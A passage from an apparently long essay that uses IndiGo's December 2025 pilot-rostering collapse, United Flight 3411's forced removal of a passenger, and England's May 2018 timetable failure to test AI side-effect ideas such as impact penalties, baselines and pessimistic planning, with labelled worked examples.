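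New flights may explain much of the difference. C. S. Randhawa, president of the Federation of Indian Pilots, told The Core that IndiGo had added around 150 flights for the winter. If those were daily flights on top of about 2,150, they would have raised the need for captains by roughly 7%, and the rules would account for only another 3% or 4%. In that case, the forecast was nearly right, and the mistake was to expand in the same season. The figures are too rough to settle this, and IndiGo itself attributes the rise to the rules.

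The airline was also losing pilots. Its total fell from 5,463 in March 2025 to 5,085 in December, according to government replies to parliament. The pilots' federation accused it of freezing recruitment during the two years it had to prepare. Naidu told parliament that IndiGo had still assured the government that it would comply fully and was ready for its winter schedule.

### From 65 captains to 2,507 cancellations

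The shortage of 65 captains was 2.7% of the requirement. Cancelling the same share of IndiGo's roughly 2,300 daily flights would mean 62 cancellations a day, or about 185 over three days, which is 7% of the actual number. Randhawa thought even that was too many and said such a gap might explain five or ten. So the shortage could have contributed to the collapse only by setting off a larger problem.

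It probably did so at night, when the new limits applied. Suppose a late-evening flight has no captain. A scheduler would normally call in a reserve, but in December IndiGo had no pilots beyond the minimum its flights needed, according to The Federal's *IndiGo boosts pilot crew buffer as exemption from FDTL rules ends today*. The flight waits for a captain coming off another one and lands at 00:15 instead of 23:45, which makes it a night landing. Its captain now has one night landing left instead of two, so a later flight that looked properly crewed earlier in the evening has no legal captain after midnight.

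If nobody can take that later flight, IndiGo cancels it. The first officer and the aircraft stay where they are, although the airline had 41 more first officers than it needed. The aircraft's next flight is then in doubt too. Crews who finish late also start their rest late, so some cannot report on time the next day.

The regulator found that IndiGo relied increasingly on deadheading (flying crew to their next assignment as passengers) and on tail swaps (moving flights from one aircraft to another). Both make flights depend on one another. For example, when a flight is late, so is any captain travelling on it to work another flight.

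Let m be the average number of further flights lost because of each lost flight. If m is below 1, a disruption that starts with N lost flights ends with

N(1 + m + m² + …) = N/(1 − m)

As an invented example, suppose each lost flight endangers two others. If reserves save 85% of those, m is 0.3, and 100 lost flights grow to 143. If reserves save 60%, m is 0.8, and the total is 500. If they save half or fewer, m is at least 1, and the losses keep growing until somebody cuts the schedule. This is why a small shortage can do so much damage in an airline that has no reserves left.

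IndiGo's punctuality fell from 35% on Tuesday 2 December to 19.7% on Wednesday. It cancelled more than 550 flights on Thursday and far more on Friday. According to Outlook India's *IndiGo Tells DGCA Cancellations Were Caused By ‘Compounding Effect’*, the airline later told the regulator that it had made Friday's cancellations to stabilise operations and reposition aircraft and staff. Managers chose this reset, as they did at Southwest. Connor (2025), in *IndiGo cancellations snarl India's air travel for fourth day*, put Friday's cancellations at about 1,000, including every departure from New Delhi. Naidu's figure of 706 flights operated suggests a number closer to 1,600, which better fits the three-day total of 2,507. In that case, the reset accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total.

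The shortage of captains was not the only trigger. IndiGo also cited technical glitches, the switch to the winter timetable, bad weather and congestion. Storyboard18's *DGCA gives IndiGo 24-hour final extension, mandates response today* mentions a cyclone in southern India and an emergency software update to the airline's A320 aircraft in late November, which reportedly complicated crew scheduling. An airline with reserves might have coped with these disruptions.

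### Was IndiGo short of pilots at all?

A review by the civil aviation ministry concluded that IndiGo had enough pilots. Hindustan Times obtained an internal document from the review, which said the airline had 4,575 pilots for 307 Airbus aircraft in November. At six crews of two per aircraft, which the review treated as global best practice, IndiGo needed only 3,684 and had 891 to spare. The review blamed scheduling for the disruption, according to the summary in Accuracy Shipping's *DGCA committee files report on IndiGo chaos, contents confidential*. The review also found that pilots were flying only 55% of the 100 hours a month that the rules allow.

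The figure of 4,575 looks like a mix-up, because IndiGo said it *needed* exactly that many captains and first officers in November. The number available in December was 4,551. The difference hardly changes the result, and even Randhawa's stricter standard of seven crews per aircraft leaves a surplus of about 250.

The benchmark is a weaker part of the argument because a fixed number of crews per aircraft does not reflect how many of an airline's flights land after midnight, which matters a great deal under the new rules. Low flying hours do not prove there was slack either. A pilot can reach the daily duty limit with few hours in the air, since waiting between flights and deadheading also count as duty time.

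IndiGo therefore had too few captains for the schedule it had chosen and the way it rostered crew. A different roster might have covered the same flights with the same people, but neither the ministry's benchmark nor IndiGo's figures can show whether one existed.

### What the regulator found

On 17 January 2026, the DGCA blamed the disruption on "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the new rules, weak management and "deficiencies in system software support" (Joy, *DGCA slaps Rs 22.20 crore fine on IndiGo over December flight disruptions*). It found that managers had an "overriding focus" on getting the most out of crews, aircraft and the network. The regulator's statement of 20 January describes rosters designed "to operate at the limits of permissible duty periods", with "minimal recovery margins" (Free Press Journal, *IndiGo Now Has Enough Pilots To Meet New Duty Norms*,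 2026).

This is what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts when an optimiser's objective leaves out recovery time and only the legal limit stops it from cutting further. But human planners told to maximise utilisation would have produced much the same rosters. IndiGo's objective is not public, so the match with the theorem does not show that an algorithm made the choice.

The regulator said very little about software and did not name a program or describe a fault in its announcement. Randhawa said that IndiGo had been bringing in new software to support its winter expansion when "things went wrong", but he gave no details. He leads a union body that was defending the new rules, so he had reason to blame something else.

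The regulator's findings about management were much more detailed. It cautioned the chief executive, Pieter Elbers, for inadequate oversight and warned the chief operating officer for failing to assess the winter schedule and the new rules together. It ordered IndiGo to remove the head of its operations control centre from that job and warned three other managers responsible for flight operations and crew planning. According to The Wire (2026), the regulator also opened an inquiry into its own conduct.

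On this evidence, managers were responsible for most of the failure. They either underestimated how many crew they needed or expanded too fast. They also let pilot numbers fall and told the government they were ready. Software may have built the tight rosters, but if so, it was probably doing what managers wanted.

### Fines, exemptions and promises

The regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, about $2.45 million. Six penalties of 3 million rupees each covered failings such as inadequate margins in the rosters. The other 204 million was for the 68 days from 5 December to 10 February on which IndiGo did not fully follow the duty rules, at 3 million a day. IndiGo also had to provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which the regulator releases in stages as it verifies reforms. The regulator tied 150 million of the guarantee to digital systems and operational resilience, and the rest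 to leadership, staffing, rostering and the board's oversight.

For most of those 68 days the airline was exempt from some of the rules. On 5 December the regulator withdrew a clause on weekly rest, as South First (2025) reported, and on 6 December it excused IndiGo from two night-duty provisions until 10 February. In effect the government restored some slack by letting tired pilots work more. It also ordered the airline to fly less, first by 5% and then by 10%.

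The reduced schedule did more than new staff to give IndiGo spare captains. In January the airline reported 2,400 captains against a requirement of 2,280, a surplus of 120 compared with an earlier shortage of 65. If both sets of figures count the same group of pilots, the number of captains had risen by only 43, while the number needed had fallen by 142.

IndiGo's own exemptions ended on schedule, but the wider rules are still not fully in force. In October 2026 the regulator extended a set of relaxations for the third time, to 31 March 2027, according to Sam's *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027* (2026). These let pilots make three night landings in some cases if they then rest for twice as long as they were on duty. The airlines' federation, which includes IndiGo, says the full rules could require around 25% more pilots, whereas IndiGo had forecast 3%. The regulator has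 promised not to ease the rules further after March, and pilots' groups want the weekly-rest provisions back, as Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (2026) reports. IndiGo's managing director, Rahul Bhatia, complained in July that the rules reduce "productivity in the cockpit" and make Indian airlines uncompetitive. Elbers has left, and IndiGo has appointed Willie Walsh, the former head of the airlines' global trade body, to succeed him, according to The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026).

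India's competition authority opened a separate investigation on 4 February 2026. Its preliminary view was that IndiGo, with its large market share, had restricted passengers' choice by cancelling thousands of flights. IndiGo denies any abuse. In a summary attached to the Competition Commission of India's *Notice Inviting Public Comments on the Commitment Application* (2026), it describes the disruption as "a one-off event" with "partially unforeseen" causes and says the aviation regulator reached the same conclusion. The published findings do not support that. *IndiGo flight disruptions* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the regulator blamed systemic failures in planning and oversight, not only external shocks. IndiGo has also softened its account. The Wire reported that in December the airline told the regulator the combination of causes was "unforeseeable".

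To settle the case, IndiGo has offered to convene a crisis group online within 15 minutes of a large disruption, find passengers other flights within 48 to 72 hours and limit fares on new bookings, according to Prokerala's *CCI seeks public comments on IndiGo offer in abuse of market dominance* (2026). These promises apply only when IndiGo cancels more than 30% of a day's planned capacity for reasons within its control, so they might not have covered Thursday 4 December, when about 24% of flights were cancelled. None of them requires IndiGo to keep a minimum number of reserve crews. Such a requirement might have prevented the collapse. The commission had not yet decided on the offer in late August, according to Prokerala's *CCI notifies new rules for commitment applications in antitrust cases* (2026).

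### Compared with which roster?

IndiGo's case shows what can go wrong if an airline's impact penalty uses last season's roster as its baseline, even though that roster looks like a sensible alternative to doing nothing, which is a poor baseline.

Suppose a base has 100 captains. Last season's roster needed 93 of them, leaving seven spare. Under the new rules, the same flights need 103. (The proportions are IndiGo's, if it had as many captains in October as in December.) The planning software can keep every flight or drop a few, and the penalty for each choice depends on how much it changes the number of spare captains.

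| Roster | Captains needed | Spare captains | Change from the old roster under the new rules | Change from last season as it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every flight | 103 | −3 | 0 | −10 |
| Drop some flights | 97 | 3 | +6 | −4 |

An inaction baseline compares each new roster with the old one left unchanged. The old roster is three captains short under the new rules, so keeping every flight changes nothing and incurs no penalty. Dropping flights adds spare captains, and AUP would penalise that gain, so it would favour the fragile roster over the safer one.

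The inaction baseline does not penalize a system for changes that others make, which was an advantage in the sushi gridworld. At IndiGo, the regulator removed the slack, so the baseline would not penalize the software for failing to replace it.

A comparison with last season's actual roster would have exposed the problem in this example. But that baseline also penalises changes that other people make for good reasons, and it works only if last season's roster had slack. An airline that starts with seven spare captains and gives up one each season has none after seven seasons, but is never penalised for more than one at a time. The regulator's description of IndiGo's rosters suggests that they deliberately left thin margins of duty time. If the October roster was already at the limits, a comparison with it would have shown little wrong with the same margins in November.

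A measure without a baseline avoids this. The airline could count how many captains it could lose, whoever they are, and still cover every flight. This is close to the budget of uncertainty in robust planning. IndiGo's number was below zero, because it had too few captains to cover its flights even with no one out sick.

The count has to use the actual roster, hour by hour and base by base, and apply the new rules. The ministry's cruder measure, pilots per aircraft, showed a surplus of 891. A calculation based on IndiGo's forecast of 3% would have shown about 105 spare captains and would not have triggered a warning. In October 2026 the pilots' federation asked the regulator to use verified data to assess each airline's rostering and reserve capacity, according to Free Press Journal's *Pilots' Body Opposes DGCA Flight Duty Norms Extension Till March*. That would be a start, though someone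 would still have to decide how many losses an airline should be able to withstand.

### What the slack would have cost

IndiGo raised its crew buffer to about 3% by February 2026. The same buffer in November 2025 would have required about 2,495 captains, 138 more than it had. Captains are hard to hire quickly. IndiGo's recovery plan was to hire 300 captains and 600 junior first officers over a year, and experts thought even that would be difficult (Banka and Law, 2025, *IndiGo to hire 900 pilots, but it’s a tough job ahead*).

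The airline could also have scheduled fewer flights. With the captains it had, keeping a 3% buffer would have meant cutting the schedule by about 5.5%, or some 127 flights a day. From 1 November to 10 February, that comes to about 13,000 flights. This is several times the number lost in the three worst days, so the buffer doesn't look worthwhile if only those days are counted.

IndiGo cancelled more than 4,000 flights between 1 and 9 December, and the 10% schedule cut that followed removed roughly another 14,000 by 10 February. In total, the collapse eliminated around 18,000 flights. A planned reduction would have removed fewer, and passengers would have known about it before they reached the airport.

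## United Express Flight 3411, April 2017: choosing which passengers to remove

On 9 April 2017, security officers at Chicago's O'Hare airport dragged David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, off a United Express flight to Louisville to make room for airline crew. An automated ranking had put him on the list of people to remove. Fortune reported that, according to his lawyer, Dao lost two front teeth, broke his nose and suffered a concussion.

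Southwest's and IndiGo's failures disrupted hundreds of thousands of people, whereas United removed four passengers to avoid disrupting more than a hundred others. A safety method that only counts disrupted passengers would have allowed the removal, so the case tests how a method adds up harm.

### How many tickets to sell

Airlines overbook, or sell more tickets than a plane has seats, because some passengers don't turn up. *Airline Consumer Protections* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives an average no-show rate of about 10%, including people who change their tickets shortly before the flight.

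Another ticket is worth selling while its fare exceeds the expected cost of refusing somebody a seat. Suppose a plane has C seats, the airline has already sold n tickets at a non-refundable fare f, and each passenger turns up with probability p. If refusing a passenger costs the airline D, it should sell one more ticket when

f > D · p · P(at least C of the n passengers turn up)

The right-hand side is the cost of a refusal multiplied by the chance that the new passenger arrives to find the plane already full.

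This example uses an invented 70-seat flight with a $200 fare. It is the last flight of the day, when people are more likely to turn up, so the assumed no-show rate is only 5%. The calculation treats each passenger's chance of turning up as independent of the others', which is not true of families.

| Ticket | Chance that it causes a refusal | Expected cost if a refusal costs $1,000 | Expected cost if a refusal costs $10,000 |
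|---|---|---|---|
| 71st | 2.6% | $26 | $262 |
| 72nd | 11.8% | $118 | $1,179 |
| 73rd | 28.1% | $281 | $2,807 |

If a refusal costs $1,000, the airline sells 72 tickets, or 2.9% more than it has seats. That is close to United's practice in 2017. Travel Weekly reports that United typically overbooked by less than 3%, and that about one flight in 25 had too many passengers at the gate. If a refusal costs $10,000, even the 71st ticket loses money.

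So the result depends heavily on D, the amount the airline pays, which can be very different from what the passenger loses. Under the federal rules that GAO describes, a bumped passenger who reaches a domestic destination more than two hours late gets four times the one-way fare, up to $1,350. A passenger with a $200 one-way ticket gets $800 whether they miss a quiet evening at home or, as in one complaint that GAO read, a wedding.

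Consumer groups want airlines to stop overbooking, since most no-shows have already paid. A ban would not have helped Dao, and three revenue specialists told GAO that it would probably lead to fewer discounted tickets. Two of them also expected slightly higher average fares.

### What happened on the plane

Klint (2017), in *United Shares Comprehensive Timeline of UA3411*, reproduces the airline's own account. The flight had 70 seats and was overbooked by one passenger. Nobody volunteered to wait, so United resolved the overbooking before boarding by refusing a passenger who had no seat assignment, giving that person a cheque and booking them on another flight.

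Meanwhile, an earlier flight to Louisville was delayed by a maintenance problem. Four crew members were booked on it as passengers because they had to operate a flight from Louisville to Newark early the next morning. If they arrived too late, United expected to cancel at least that flight and disrupt the travel of more than 100 people. United moved the four to Flight 3411, which was already full.

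Agents now asked the seated passengers for four volunteers, offering an $800 travel credit, meals and a hotel room. Nobody accepted, so the agents turned to the ranking. A supervisor spoke to the first couple on the list, who left. Dao and his wife were next, and Dao refused to leave. The supervisor consulted a United zone controller, who said the airline would contact the authorities, then went back to ask Dao again.

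At this point one passenger offered to leave for $1,000, but United needed two volunteers to spare the Daos. Others would go only if United guaranteed they would reach Louisville that night. United would not promise this because it did not know whether the later flight, which was delayed, would leave at all. That flight did leave, several hours late, with one of the bumped passengers on board. The security officers then removed Dao by force, and when he ran back onto the plane they removed him again.

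### Software, staff and security officers

Software played a small part in choosing the passengers. According to Fox Business' *How United selects passengers for involuntary bumping*, United first bumps passengers without a seat assignment, then those who paid the lowest fares. Check-in time separates people who paid the same fare. United does not bump frequent flyers with status above ordinary membership unless everyone on board has it, in which case those with the lowest status go first. Unaccompanied children and passengers with disabilities are exempt. Gate agents do not decide the order. According to Fortune, fare class and domestic itineraries determined who was chosen on Flight 3411.

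A clerk with a passenger list could have done the same sorting by hand. Managers chose the criteria. Removing the passengers with the lowest fares first tends to save the airline money, because the compensation it owes rises with the fare.

People made the other decisions. Agents stopped raising their offer at $800, although they could have gone higher. United's president, Scott Kirby, told senators that it was "not clear why they didn't go all the way to the limit" (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *Questions, Answers, and Perspectives on the Current State of Airline Travel*, 2018). At the same hearing, Chicago's aviation commissioner said that the security officers had broken the city's procedures, which allow force only when absolutely necessary to protect safety and security. The city put four of its staff on leave.

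In *Testimony before the House Transportation & Infrastructure Committee* (Munoz, 2017), Oscar Munoz, then United's chief executive, listed the airline's mistakes as calling law enforcement when nobody's safety was at risk, rebooking the crew at the last minute, offering too little compensation, and denying its employees the authority to do the right thing. He did not list the ranking of passengers for removal as a mistake.

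The U.S. Department of Transportation (2017) found nothing wrong with the ranking either. It told United in a letter that the airline's criteria were proper and non-discriminatory, and that it saw no evidence of discrimination by race, national origin or sex. But it found that United had violated its rules by at first paying one bumped passenger too little and by not giving the Daos written notice of their rights at the airport.

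The US Department of Transportation could not determine whether United had broken the rules by bumping anyone before running out of volunteers. Witnesses disagreed about whether United had offered to let one of the Daos stay on board after another passenger volunteered for $1,000. The department called the conflict "unresolvable" and took no enforcement action. It did not examine the officers' conduct.

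### Four passengers against a hundred

Suppose a program with an AUP penalty had to choose between removing four passengers and leaving the crew behind, and each passenger's arrival was an auxiliary goal worth 10 points. Removing four people from the Louisville flight puts 40 points out of reach, while leaving the crew behind puts about 1,000 out of reach because of the passengers bound for Newark. The penalty is therefore smaller for removal, and increasing its weight, λ, widens the gap.

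That comparison is defensible. Klint, a travel writer who criticised United's account, still thinks involuntary bumping is good policy on utilitarian grounds, because one cancelled flight disrupts others. For removing passengers to do more total harm than cancelling the Newark flight, each person removed would have to lose more than 25 times as much as each passenger to Newark. A night in a hotel falls far short of that. Being dragged down the aisle might not, but nobody was considering that when they chose to make room for the crew.

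The count wrongly treats all removals as equal. None of United's ranking criteria reflects whether a passenger has already sat down, so Dao ranked exactly as he would have at the gate. An impact penalty calculated from the same data would also be the same in both cases, 10 points, because either way the passenger doesn't reach Louisville that evening.

The data also leave out how much each person minds waiting. In this invented example, an airline has to remove two of five passengers.

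| Passenger | Fare | Loss from waiting until tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| A | $120 | $3,000 |
| B | $140 | $900 |
| C | $180 | $300 |
| D | $260 | $250 |
| E | $310 | $1,500 |

If the airline ranks passengers by fare, it removes A and B, who together lose $3,900, whereas C and D would lose only $550. A penalty based on the number of passengers removed is the same for both pairs, so it gives the airline no reason to choose C and D.

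A designer might instead minimize the largest loss that any one person suffers, so that many small harms could not outweigh a severe one. With the right-hand column available, that rule would also choose C and D. Without it, every disrupted passenger counts as one unit, so the largest loss is always one and the rule cannot distinguish stranding four passengers from stranding a hundred. Accurate estimates of each passenger's loss matter more here than the method of combining them.

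### Asking passengers for their price

An airline can fill in the missing column with an auction, in which passengers who could travel later say how much money they would want and the airline takes the lowest offers. United promised such a system after the incident and tested it that summer. Passengers give their price at check-in, the software lists the willing passengers for the gate agents, and anyone on the list can still back out.

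If everyone in the example asks for exactly what waiting would cost them, the airline takes D and C for $550 in total. In practice they would probably ask for more, since United pays volunteers the amount they request. D could ask for $800 and still be cheaper than B. The airline could remove this incentive by paying each chosen volunteer the lowest offer it turned down, which here is B's $900. D's request would then affect only whether D is chosen, so exaggerating could lose D a worthwhile payment but never increase it. The airline would pay $1,800 in total.

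The minimax-regret agent described earlier asks its user which side effects are acceptable. In an auction, the people who would bear the harm name the amount they would accept, so no designer has to guess what a missed evening is worth. These amounts measure harm imperfectly, because a passenger who is short of money may accept $250 for a delay, while a richer passenger may want $2,000 for one that would hurt less. Passengers may also not know what compensation the law would entitle them to if the airline bumped them. Consumer advocates told GAO that airlines should have to tell volunteers this before they agree.

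It is hard to say whether an auction would have prevented the forced removal on Flight 3411. Some passengers cared more about getting to Louisville that night than about the money, but agents never found out whether a higher offer would have worked. Four volunteers at $2,000 each would have cost $8,000, or at most $80 for each passenger on the Newark flight.

United also raised its maximum offer to $10,000, though agents need approval from more senior managers for larger amounts. It cut overbooking on small aircraft and on the last flights of the day. Kirby said that United had previously allowed overbooking by one passenger on about half of its 50-seat jet flights, and no longer allowed it on any. He said United cut overbooking across the network partly because bumping passengers cost more, as the ticket calculation would predict.

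Two other changes were constraints, which work without anyone assigning a value to the harm. Since 27 April 2017, United has not allowed its staff to make seated passengers give up their places unless safety or security is at risk. Travelling crew must also book at least 60 minutes before departure unless the flight has empty seats, so conflicts over seats should come up before boarding. Together these rules would have kept Dao in his seat, but United wrote them only after he was hurt.

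### Bumping before and after

Involuntary bumping was already becoming rarer. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* for 2016 shows that United bumped 7.7 of every 100,000 passengers against their will in 2015 and 4.3 in 2016. Delta's rate in 2016 was 1.0, although it bumped a larger share of its passengers than United did when volunteers are included. Delta had about 105 volunteers for each passenger it bumped involuntarily, while United had about 17. An airline can evidently oversell many flights and still bump very few people against their will if it finds enough volunteers.

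United told the Senate committee that its involuntary bumping in September 2017 was 92% lower than a year earlier, with none on 23 days of the month. The auction can't explain most of that drop, because United had tested it only in Cleveland and Phoenix and was still extending it to the rest of the network when it wrote to the committee. Higher offers and less overbooking probably contributed more.

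Across the larger US airlines, the rate of involuntary bumping fell from about 10 per 100,000 passengers in 2012 to about 1 in 2018, the last year in GAO's report. The number of volunteers for each person bumped involuntarily rose from 9 to 33 over the same period. The 2018 figures also include flights that regional partners operate for the big airlines. United's 2016 figures did not, so they would not have included a flight like 3411, which Republic Airways operated.

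Overbooking causes only some of the remaining involuntary bumping. Kirby said that about two-thirds of United's involuntary bumping came from operational problems, such as weight limits in bad weather or a smaller replacement aircraft. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, some airlines had to use smaller planes and bumped a significant number of passengers. When airlines switch to a smaller plane for operational or safety reasons, the law generally doesn't require them to pay bumped passengers even the $800 that someone with a $200 ticket would otherwise be owed.

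## The English rail timetable of May 2018: train plans that lacked drivers

On 20 May 2018, Britain's railways changed 46% of passenger train times, the largest revision ever made to the national timetable. The new timetable failed within days at Northern, which runs local trains across the north of England, and at Govia Thameslink Railway (GTR), which runs commuter trains through and around London. Too few of their drivers were qualified for the routes and trains the new timetable assigned them, though both operators said they employed enough drivers.

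The fullest account is the Office of Rail and Road's *Independent Inquiry into the Timetable Disruption in May 2018* (2018), led by the rail regulator's chair, Stephen Glaister. On an average weekday during the disruption, Northern failed to run about 310 of its 2,810 planned trains and GTR about 470 of its 3,880. Both companies had already failed to run about 5% of their trains in the fortnight before, so the new timetable probably accounts for around 450 of the 780 trains lost each weekday.

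### From a train path to a driver

Forty weeks before a new timetable begins, operators ask Network Rail, the public company that runs the track, for *paths*, which are slots on the track at particular times. Network Rail's planners settle conflicts between the requests and send back a national timetable 26 weeks before the start. Each operator then decides which trains will run which services and divides the work into daily duties for drivers and conductors. After consulting managers and unions, it turns the duties into rosters for named people. Northern normally begins its main union consultation eight weeks before the start and posts the rosters two weeks before.

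A driver also needs *route knowledge*, which is a safety qualification for each line, and separate training for each type of train. Operators can't build up route knowledge far in advance because it lapses after six months without use, as Modern Railways' *Driver route knowledge issues hit GTR and Northern following 20 May changes* explains. They normally receive the national timetable about six months before it takes effect. Useful training therefore starts roughly when the timetable arrives, and each week the timetable is late leaves one week less for training.

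### Two late decisions

Northern's plan for May depended on electric trains running between Manchester and Preston through Bolton. Network Rail had already delayed completion of the electrification from December 2016 to December 2017, and then to May 2018. Its engineers had investigated the ground at 60 of 1,700 sites. When construction began, they found sand and uncharted mine workings, and 65% of the bored piles failed between April and June 2017. They closed the line over Christmas to catch up but finished only 75% of the foundations they had planned. On 5 January 2018 the board in charge, chaired by the Department for Transport, abandoned the May completion date because meeting it would have required closing the line for another five weeks and putting about 10,000 people a day on buses.

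Northern now had to find 47 diesel vehicles, most of them intended for improvements elsewhere or kept as spares at depots. It had to change its plans across almost the whole network, and had 16 weeks to do work that normally takes 40.

GTR was due to run 20 trains an hour each way through central London from May 2018, and 24 from December. Its trouble began in May 2017 when, as a precaution, it proposed starting with 18 and adding trains more gradually. The Department for Transport agreed in principle in August but took until 31 October to approve the change, because it was checking what the slower start would cost. By then the deadline for bids had passed, and GTR had bid for the higher frequency, as its contract required.

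Deleting two trains an hour from the finished timetable left some stations with unacceptable gaps between trains, so the planners had to rewrite much of it. Everyone had assumed that the deletions would be enough. Between January and March, GTR sent more than 4,200 revised train schedules to the Network Rail department that was also rewriting Northern's timetable. GTR received its new timetable on 9 April, six weeks before the start.

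### Enough drivers, too few who knew the routes

A company can have spare drivers and still cancel trains. For example, a hypothetical depot has ten drivers. Four know only the line north of London, four know only the line south of it, and two know both. The old timetable has four northern duties and four southern ones, so the depot can cover all eight with two drivers to spare. The new timetable joins the lines, and each of its eight duties covers both. A driver who knows only half the route can take a train if a second driver who knows the other half comes along as a *pilot*.

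| Situation | Drivers available | Duties covered |
|---|---|---|
| Old timetable | 10 | 8 of 8 |
| New timetable, no pilots | 10 | 2 of 8 |
| New timetable, with pilots | 10 | 6 of 8 |
| New timetable, four drivers away on training | 6 | 4 of 8 |
| New timetable, after their training | 10 | 8 of 8 |

Training four drivers, two from each side, solves the problem but makes it worse while they are away. If the depot keeps the old timetable a little longer, it can train two drivers at a time and cancel no trains.

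GTR had known since 2016 that it would not have enough trained drivers by May 2018, and it planned to use pilots (drivers who already knew the route) through central London. Modern Railways reports that some trains needed three drivers while drivers learned the route. Until early 2018, it was unclear which drivers needed to learn which routes. A new tunnel connecting the East Coast Main Line to the central London route opened in February, but drivers had only six trains a day on which to learn it.

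Northern's extra training came partly from another late project. A closure between Blackpool and Preston, planned for 19 weeks, lasted 22. Northern decided this was close enough to six months that drivers needed retraining, although no regulation required it. Retraining 450 drivers for three days each added up to 1,350 days. Switching from electric to diesel trains added another 310 days. When the new timetable began, 1,450 days of training were still outstanding.

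Northern expected to finish the Blackpool retraining by 29 July. If it had spread all 1,450 days evenly over the weekdays until then, about 29 drivers would have been away at a time. At the three depots with the worst problems, 700 drivers covered about 2,300 trains a day, so 29 absences might mean losing 95 trains a day. This rough figure is well short of the 170 or so extra trains that Northern was losing each weekday. Untrained drivers who were at work but couldn't take their assigned trains must explain some of the rest.

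The rosters probably explain more. Northern had not agreed new rosters at Manchester Piccadilly, Manchester Victoria or Leeds, so it reverted to the last agreed ones and matched people to trains hour by hour. Crews ended up in the wrong places, as they had at Southwest. GTR posted its drivers' rosters on 18 May, which left two days to find volunteers to fill the gaps.

Neither company had time to optimise its driver duties, and inefficient duties need more drivers for the same trains. IndiGo had the opposite problem, because its rosters were over-optimised. GTR later argued that with more time it could have covered the timetable with its existing drivers, but the inquiry could not confirm this.

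### Two weeks in the north, eight in the south

Northern brought in a reduced timetable on 4 June, cutting 168 trains a day. In the third week, its delays returned to their earlier level, and it ran more trains than before 20 May. It restored three-quarters of the cut services on 30 July. Passengers on the Lakes Line to Windermere had no trains from 4 June to 2 July, partly because Northern needed the line's drivers for training.

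GTR took longer and did not adopt a stable interim timetable until 15 July. It had expected to leave out 80 to 100 trains a day at first and restore them over three weeks, but its problems grew from 23 May.

### How much was software?

The inquiry found no evidence that technology was a primary cause of the disruption. Network Rail's planners built the timetable with a computer system but did not use it to its full capability, and the operators' systems were not fully integrated with it. Moving data between the systems could introduce errors, and some clashes appeared only when Network Rail merged the operators' plans.

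People made the important decisions. Officials decided how many Thameslink trains to run, and a board decided how long to wait for the Bolton line. Planners worked through rejected trains one by one, managers negotiated rosters with unions, and instructors taught routes on moving trains. Software can draft driver duties, much as it builds crew pairings for airlines, and could have counted the duties that no qualified driver was free to take. But it would have needed a finished timetable and an up-to-date record of which routes each driver was qualified to drive, and the timetable was finished too late.

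The Office of Rail and Road's *Inquiry into May 2018 network disruption* summary concluded that Network Rail, GTR, Northern, the Department for Transport and the regulator itself had all made mistakes. Glaister concluded that "nobody took charge." The interim report criticised Network Rail's timetabling department most, which it considered best placed to see the danger and act. It also found that GTR had a better chance to prepare than Northern, and had not tested its driver plans against the risks it knew about.

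The regulator was judging a failure it had played a part in, and it relied on information that the companies volunteered. But it did criticise itself for the investigation into the late timetable that it had opened in February 2018, which looked only at whether passengers could plan their journeys and not at whether operators could staff the trains.

### Who knew enough to wait?

A pessimistic planner, who acts on the worst plausible case, would have prepared for the Bolton line to be late. By autumn 2017, even less cautious planners had reason to do so. Network Rail warned in a September review that the May date might be "over optimistic". In October, Northern told the Department for Transport that Network Rail's own plan pointed to August 2018. Northern sent that warning to the part of the department that dealt with train operators, which had no formal way of passing such reports to the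 part that dealt with infrastructure.

The same month, Network Rail's timetablers told the programme board that there was no alternative timetable if the work was late. They kept building a timetable that assumed the work would be on time. They later explained that they had no remit to argue for anything else and would have been "overruled".

So someone in the chain had the information needed to defer the Bolton plan. The driver shortage was harder to see. GTR knew it would be short of trained drivers, but not how much the late timetable would worsen the shortage. Northern had more drivers than it needed by headcount, but it says its revised training needs became clear only on 13 April, when it issued its new duties. On 9 May it still expected to run a full service. Nobody had worked out the consequences, and a planner can't make pessimistic assumptions about a quantity its model leaves out.

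The pessimistic agent described earlier hands difficult decisions to a trusted mentor, but the railway had nobody in that role. The head of Network Rail's timetabling department told a parliamentary committee that there was "no single organisation or guiding mind" to weigh the benefits of the new timetable against the risks.

### When the old timetable stops being safe

On 1 February 2018, Northern asked Network Rail to keep the existing national timetable in May. An industry group rejected the request two weeks later. Other operators had contracts based on the new timetable, trains were due to move between companies, and undoing the changes would have taken a lot of work. The inquiry could not determine whether Northern's request was practical. It concluded that some disruption was probably unavoidable by then under any option considered, and that the decision should have been made by autumn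 2017 at the latest, preferably by August.

Railway managers made four cautious decisions in the year before the collapse, and being cautious was not enough to make them work.

| Decision | When | Was a fallback ready? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan diesel trains through Bolton for December 2017 | Summer 2017, in step with the planning schedule | Yes, a diesel timetable | Planners kept to the normal sequence |
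| Start Thameslink at 18 trains an hour | October 2017, 11 weeks after bids were due | No | A major rewrite |
| Give up on electric trains through Bolton for May 2018 | January 2018, seven weeks after Network Rail issued the timetable | No | Northern had 16 weeks to replan |
| Keep ScotRail's existing timetable | February 2018 | Yes, the existing timetable | Network Rail put it into effect |

ScotRail, the main operator in Scotland, made the latest of these decisions, after learning that its new trains would not be ready. It reported that the change went well. ScotRail could wait because it could still run its old timetable, whereas Thameslink had no finished plan for 18 trains an hour. An automated planner with a rule to defer under uncertainty would therefore need data on how long its fallback plan remains usable. Without that, it might have made the same late reduction that GTR and the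 department made.

Recoverable robustness comes closer to what the railway needed, because it requires planners to work out the repair in advance. For May 2018, the repair would have been a second timetable for diesel trains. Network Rail said that neither it nor the operators had enough planners to prepare one alongside such a large change. That may be true, but they ended up having to write one in a hurry.

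### What waiting would have cost

The next date for a new timetable was 9 December, 29 weeks later. GTR's disruption lasted about eight weeks. If waiting until December would certainly have prevented the disruption, it was worthwhile for GTR's passengers as long as a day of disruption hurt them more than 3.6 times as much as a day of the new timetable would have helped. If a planner in autumn 2017 had put the chance of such a collapse at one in five, a day of disruption would have had to hurt more than 18 times as much to justify waiting.

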